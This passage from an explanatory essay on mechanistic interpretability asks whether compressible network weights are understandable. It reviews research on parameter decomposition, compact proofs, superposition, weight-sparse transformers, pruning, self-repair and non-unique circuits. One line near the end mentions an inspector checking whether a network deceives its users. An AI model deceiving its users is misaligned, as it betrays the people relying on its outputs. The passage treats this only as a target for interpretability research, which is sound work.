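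A search can also find combinations of supposedly unneeded patterns whose removal ruins the output. The average KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance to such searches would be too strict, because a search can exploit random interference that never matters in practice. But they don't know how much resistance is enough. With too little, explanations that work for individual sentences may not combine into an explanation of the whole network.

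There is better evidence that the patterns reflect the network and not just the method. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many patterns, the number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000. In the same test, transcoders, which learn to imitate a network's layers using a long list of features, used more features roughly in line with the number available. Decomposing a network with Gaussian weights would also be a useful control, which Heap and colleagues have applied to sparse autoencoders.

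Many of the patterns have recognisable roles. One responds to the word "it", and another to words such as "and" and "or". A pair of patterns in the second layer directs attention to recent tokens across several attention heads, which are the parallel units that move information between tokens. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced that attention, while removing most other patterns from the same matrix changed it very little. A researcher who studied each head separately could miss this, because the computation is spread across several heads.

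The researchers also edited the network by hand. They found a pattern that was active when the model was about to complete an emoticon, and changed the pattern's output so that the model predicted the letter "o" instead. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable case.

The main objection to parameter decomposition is that its descriptions are short only by its own measure. Each pattern consists of two vectors with a total of 1,536 to 3,840 numbers, so the 10,000 active patterns contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, which may be no fewer than the 28 million weights they replace. The description is shorter when it covers a single token, because an inspector then needs to consider only 2% of the patterns. That still leaves 205 patterns to understand and nearly 21,000 pairs that might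 interact, and specifying which 205 are in use takes about 1,440 bits.

Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a short list of the weights a network uses is only a proxy for a short explanation of what it does with them. Their diagrams show how strongly one pattern influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagrams alone. They also say the field has no principled measure of how simple a pattern's computation is. A network with 67 million weights is also less than a hundredth the size of the 8-billion-weight example.

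### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Researchers can judge an explanation by what it lets them prove, instead of relying on a reader's impression of simplicity. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small networks to prove that the networks reach at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof shorter, because it shows which cases don't need separate checks.

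They trained 151 networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had one attention head and only about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks got 99.92% of sequences right.

The networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. A single pattern dominates the matrix that sets attention between numbers, with a singular value of about 7,800 compared with 13 for the next largest.

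Without this explanation, the only way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible sequences. A shorter proof splits the network into the path that sets attention, the path that copies numbers, and a direct path from input to output. Attention takes a weighted average of what it copies, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them would if repeated. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. An even shorter proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number.

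| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than the full check, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 points lower. This is good evidence that understanding a network can reduce the work needed to verify it. Gross and colleagues also found that the guarantees were usually tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better, though the relationship was fairly loose.

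*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to score explanations from any interpretability method. The tightness of the guarantee measures accuracy, and the length of the proof measures simplicity. An explanation that sounds convincing but leaves out something important would produce a weak guarantee.

The shortest proof guarantees only 70% because the explanation leaves out many small terms in the weights. These have little effect in practice, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum will typically be about 10, but a proof that doesn't track the signs has to allow for 100. The problem grows when the output of one matrix passes through another. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices that set attention, the error they had to allow for was orders of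 magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel out. If so, a deep network could follow a simple algorithm almost perfectly even though there is no short proof that it does. They suggest that future work could settle for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst case.

Even the shortest proof in the table takes 2 million operations, which is trivial for a computer but far too many for a person to follow by hand. People can understand the result because the researchers first found a one-sentence explanation by examining the weights. They then used the proofs to check that explanation, and Gross and colleagues say they gained no qualitatively new insights from the proofs.

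### Counting the reader's effort

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to include the reader in the description length. They treat an explanation as a diagram of connected parts, each with a meaning that a person can understand, and give its length as

L = L_rep + L_int

L_rep is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and their connections. L_int is the number of bits needed to relate the parts to ideas the reader already has. Rewriting a network more compactly improves the explanation by this measure only if L_rep falls by at least as much as L_int rises. Minified code, for example, fails this test if shortening the code removes fewer bits from L_rep than it adds to L_int.

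They illustrate L_rep with a small classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each part or connection takes 16. As a single matrix, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into a shared part and separate parts for animal and colour reduces this to 1,824 bits. If the colour part doesn't need the shared signal, removing that connection brings the total to 1,744 bits. Removing it also makes the classifier easier to understand, because a reader can consider colour without thinking about the animal.

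This example is too simple to show how often the two goals agree. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea on any trained network, so it doesn't measure how much of a real network's behaviour a short diagram could recover.

People expect compression to usually help them understand networks because of a conjecture called explanatory optimism. It holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. On this view, a network that performs a task well must have learned regularities in the task, and people often have concepts for the same regularities. This argument is plausible for addition or grammar, but less so for tasks where a network far outperforms people.

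Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always improves the explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to forms that people find easier. But a researcher still has to find such a code. Someone might choose one that favours sparse connections, for example, because sparse diagrams seem easy to read, and the proof would then apply only if people do find them easier. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that a concise description isn't necessarily easy for a person to interpret, and that the difficulty depends on the reader's goals and background. Applying their test to a real network would require a way to measure that difficulty, which their framework does not provide.

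## The case that compressible weights can still be hard to understand

People might not be able to understand even the shortest possible description of a network. Critics of inferring "understandable" from "compressible" give several possible reasons for this, and they have evidence from real networks for some of them.

### Short descriptions and noise

The output of a secure pseudorandom generator is extremely compressible but looks random to anyone without the seed. If the seed has 256 bits, there are about 10^77 possibilities to try. Even with the seed, there is probably no simpler way to explain why the 500,000th digit is a one than to run the generator.

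Meaningful content can look random too. Text in the four-letter alphabet from earlier takes 2 bits per letter with the fixed-length code 00, 01, 10, 11 and an average of 1.75 with the fitted code 0, 10, 110, 111. In the longer file, 69% of the digits are zeros, so a reader can tell that it isn't noise. In the shorter file, half are zeros on average, and no digit helps predict the next. It still contains the whole message, but without the code table nobody could distinguish it from coin flips, because any remaining pattern would have allowed a still shorter file.

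The shorter file is also harder to read in parts. The extra quarter of a bit per letter in the fixed-length code lets a reader decode one part without the others. The thousandth letter, for example, is always at digits 1,999 and 2,000, whereas a reader of the fitted code has to decode the first 999 letters to find it.

Trained networks are probably not close to either extreme. Their files contain many unnecessary bits, and gradual training seems bad at finding computations that look like noise. In experiments by Finzi and colleagues, networks made no progress at predicting the cellular automaton rule 30. These examples show that a short description doesn't guarantee understanding, but they don't show that ordinary networks are unreadable.

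### Fitting three features into two units

Superposition is a more realistic reason why compact networks may be hard to read. A layer with two units can represent three features if usually only one feature is active at a time. The signal from the two units is a point in a plane, so the network can represent French text, computer code and chess as three arrows of length 1, 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the signal by that feature's arrow, entry by entry, and adding up the results.

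| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | French reading | Code reading | Chess reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Chess | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| French and code | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the later layer can recover it perfectly by treating negative readings as zero. Two active features give weaker readings, and all three cancel out, leaving the same signal as when none is active.

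Someone who looked at one unit at a time would find this confusing. Unit 1 is positive for French and equally negative for code and chess, while unit 2 does not respond to French. Giving each feature its own unit would be clearer, but the layer would need three units instead of two, and 50% more weights leading into and out of it.

Larger layers can hold many more overlapping features. In a signal with 4,096 entries, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/64, so ten other features active at the same strength would disturb a reading by about 0.05.

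In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured how many extra units a network needed to avoid this mixing. They trained a language model on children's stories, with 8,192 units in each of its five MLP layers. For each token, the network sets all but the eight most active units in each layer to zero. An ordinary network reached the same loss with only 1,024 units per layer.

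The researchers tested 100 units from each network with explanations from a language model, much as Heap and colleagues did. The explanations were right about new examples 87% of the time for the sparse network and 61% for the ordinary one; guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network with 8,192 units per layer scored 67%, so the extra units alone don't explain the sparse network's higher score.

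High scores like these can be misleading, since random networks can also do well on such tests. Stronger evidence comes from removing units. For 14 of 15 test prompts, Korznikov and colleagues could keep 50 or fewer MLP units, switch off the rest, and still preserve at least 95% of the predicted word's probability. The median number of units kept was 12. They also trained ordinary layers to imitate the sparse ones. Each ordinary unit mixed about 150 of the sparse units, so fitting the same computation into fewer units had made each unit harder to read.

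Superposition may be less of a problem in practice than this suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that ordinary MLP units give as sparse a description of a language model's computations as sparse autoencoder features do.

### Training with few connections

Another way to discourage superposition is to limit the connections between units, because a unit with very few connections can't easily share a concept with many others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code with most of the weights set to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. They gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest networks.

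The researchers tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task with the rest of the network fixed at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than circuits in an ordinary network with the same overall loss.

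The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later in the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's value to the place where the string has to close.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the network close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The network made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Predicting a new mistake is good evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit.

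The sparse networks took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability, partly because chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Leo Gao's *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this a "terrible cost". The researchers also struggled to keep circuits readable in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the 8 billion in the running example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes both problems as unsolved.

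It is less clear whether the sparse networks need more bits, because zeros take up little space. When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording each nonzero weight's position takes about 11.4 bits, so a 16-bit weight takes about 27 bits in total. A sparse network's file would therefore be smaller than an ordinary network's if it reached the same loss with fewer than about 58% as many nonzero weights as the ordinary network. Making the sparse network ten times larger with the same number of nonzero weights would add only about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues found that networks enlarged in this way were more capable and easier to interpret, so making networks readable may increase computation much more than file size.

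The network may also not use the small circuit that a search finds. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the difference in circuit size on English text, then searched for a circuit that does a nonsense task, continuing a sentence about a woman with "when" and one about a man with "is". About 30 nodes (units and signal entries) were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for the real task of choosing "she" or "he". The network had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so the search had probably built the circuit out of unrelated pieces.

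Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori's version also set unused nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have had about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested MLP weights one at a time instead of searching for circuits. They removed each weight and had a language model write a short program to predict where in a text the removal would matter. A program passed if restoring the weight only in the predicted places undid at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than a quarter. This table shows the share of nonzero weights whose programs reliably passed on new text.

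| Network | Weights with a reliable explanation |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code by Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on stories by Drori | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on stories by Drori | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 0.4% |

The share of weights with a reliable explanation was about six times higher in Drori's sparsely trained network than in the other network. The two have the same design, so the increase came from sparse training. But even in the best network, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. The explanations also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

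### Pruning after training

Removing unnecessary weights from an ordinary network after training would take much less compute than sparse training. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested whether this makes ResNet-50, an image classifier, easier to interpret. They repeatedly removed a fifth of its remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network.

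At each stage, they compared where 2,048 units were active in pictures with the areas people had labelled as objects, textures and other concepts. They counted a unit as interpretable if the areas where it was most active overlapped enough with those labelled as one concept. The number of interpretable units hardly changed until only about a sixth of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy.

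However, they removed only connections and tested only what each unit responds to. Having fewer connections could make a network easier to trace without improving its score on that test. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found that after training and pruning, the units of small image networks fell into more distinct groups than those of random networks, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. But grouped connections don't guarantee separate computations. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning made a vision transformer's weights more modular without making its computation more modular.

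Gao and colleagues found some evidence that pruned language models can still be hard to understand. The circuits they pruned from an ordinary network were 16 times larger than those they pruned from a sparse one. They also note that circuits pruned from ordinary language models in earlier work were too large to interpret directly.

Quantization seems even less likely to help, because rounding each weight to 3 bits leaves all the connections in place, even if an engineer then rewrites the network as simple logic gates.

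### When other components compensate

Researchers often judge what a component does by ablation, which means removing it and measuring how the output changes. This can mislead them if the rest of the network compensates. Suppose a component adds 4 points to the score of the right answer, and a second component responds to it by subtracting 1.5. Removing the first component also removes the second one's response, so the score falls by only 2.5, and the researcher underestimates the first component's contribution by more than a third.

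*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that removing single attention heads from several models caused similar but incomplete compensation, known as self-repair. The self-repair was noisy, and its amount varied from head to head.

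Self-repair looks like redundancy, as if a spare component switches on when the main one fails. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a different explanation. The paper tested four open models, each with about 7 to 9 billion weights, on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two units accounted for 53 to 57% of its preference for the right answer.

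The researchers changed the signal from these main units in steps instead of deleting it. A spare component would do nothing until most of the signal had gone. A component that always opposed the signal would instead change in proportion to it. They describe a component's contribution to the right answer as

contribution = own + γ · λ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal, from 1 in normal operation to −1 when fully reversed. The term *own* is the part that doesn't depend on the main signal, and γ is fixed. If γ is negative, the component works against the main units.

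Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded significantly to the main signal in this way, and 52 of those worked against it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. In Gemma, one unit normally reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 2.1 points, but increased it by up to 3.9 points as the researchers weakened and then reversed the main signal.

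If this explanation is right, self-repair is often evidence that two parts of a network counteract each other, rather than evidence of a backup copy. But the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ for other components. The straight-line pattern also fails when they move the signal outside its normal range.

Compact backup circuits may be uncommon. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things. A second search found no strong replacement circuit in any of the models. The paper acknowledges that many small connections could still provide a backup that the search would miss.

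### Several explanations for one behaviour

Redundancy causes a different problem if several parts of a network can each produce the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves.

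They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit. Different interpretations can describe different algorithms. For example, both of these formulas compute XOR:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of possible circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This suggests that spare capacity allows more competing interpretations.

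The counts may exaggerate the problem for real networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, and many circuits can get all four right by luck. Some of the circuits may also differ only in connections that do nothing. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large language models, but they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

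Some evidence points to the same problem in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that in models from three families, two or more groups of units can each be enough to produce the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which several pathways in Llama 2 7B simultaneously contributed the same answer.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives conditions under which two circuits with few shared connections both explain a task. The main condition is that the two sets of connections make nearly the same contribution to the output. The proof assumes that such sets exist, so it doesn't show how common they are.

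As Méloux and colleagues note, an explanation can be useful if it predicts what a network does, even if another explanation predicts it equally well. The lack of a unique explanation matters more to someone who wants to change the network, because editing one of two parallel pathways may leave the other producing the old answer.

Edits can also affect abilities they weren't meant to change. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of large components with circuits made of individual units. Circuits of large components stayed much the same across examples of a task, but removing one harmed other tasks as much as the task it was found for. Circuits of individual units were specific to a task, but they shared few units from one example to the next.

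### More than anyone can read

A network could have a single clear explanation for each part and still contain too much for anyone to read. If 8 billion weights hold 2 bits of knowledge each, as in the experiments with invented biographies, the total is 16 billion bits. At 3 bits per token, ordinary English would need about 5.3 billion tokens, or roughly 4 billion words, to hold that much. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would take over 90 years to finish. A thousand people could split the text and finish in about five weeks, but none of them would know all of it.

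*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues more generally that some tasks require a lot of information. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go as well as a trained network, and any small set would leave out much of what makes the network good. Everyday facts, such as what balloons are made of, don't compress well either, so a network that stores such facts about thousands of kinds of object can't have a very short description.

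Lillicrap and Kording conclude that it is better to try to understand how a network learns than to try to understand its finished weights. A program of under 100 lines can train a network to recognise objects, and students can understand the architecture, the training rule and the loss. This knowledge also helps engineers build new networks, whereas the finished weights are useful mainly for the task they already do. Nobody can take in all the training data, but people can understand how training turns data into a network. They accept that someone may eventually find a compact way to describe trained networks.

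Knowing the training rule doesn't help much with predicting what a particular network will do. The training program and data determine the weights, but the only general way to find those weights is to run the training. Similarly, a few short equations govern how planets move, but working out where several planets will be in a million years takes a long calculation. The training rule may explain why networks tend to have some property without showing whether a particular network has it.

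### Understanding only what matters

One reply to the argument from volume is that nobody needs to understand everything in a network. A reader can check what an encyclopedia says about balloons without reading the other articles. Similarly, an inspector may only want to know whether a network deceives its users, or why it refuses some requests.

Gao and colleagues propose to save computation by "seeking to understand less". They would train a sparse network on a narrow set of important situations and link it to an ordinary network through bridges, small layers that translate signals between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse network's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change for the ordinary network, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

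This reply depends on being able to find the relevant parts, and a network may not have an index as an encyclopedia does. Finding one circuit that produces a behaviour also doesn't rule out others. To show that a network never behaves in a certain way, an inspector might have to check every part that could cause the behaviour, which could be most of the network.

It also matters whether researchers try to compress the weights or the behaviour. People who inspect a network mainly care about its behaviour, and a narrow behaviour can have a short description even if the weights don't. But a description fitted to behaviour can be wrong about how the network produces that behaviour. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that a popular tool for tracing computations replaced a chain of steps in a toy network with a sum of single steps that gave the same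 output.

Such a mistake can lead to wrong predictions. Drori searched for circuits using sentences that mention a man and a woman, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The right pronoun matches the first name. Many of the circuits chose the opposite gender to the second name, which gives the same answer in all these sentences. When both people had the same gender, those circuits almost always got the pronoun wrong, while the full network was right 81% of the time. A researcher who tested only the original kind of sentence would not have noticed the difference.
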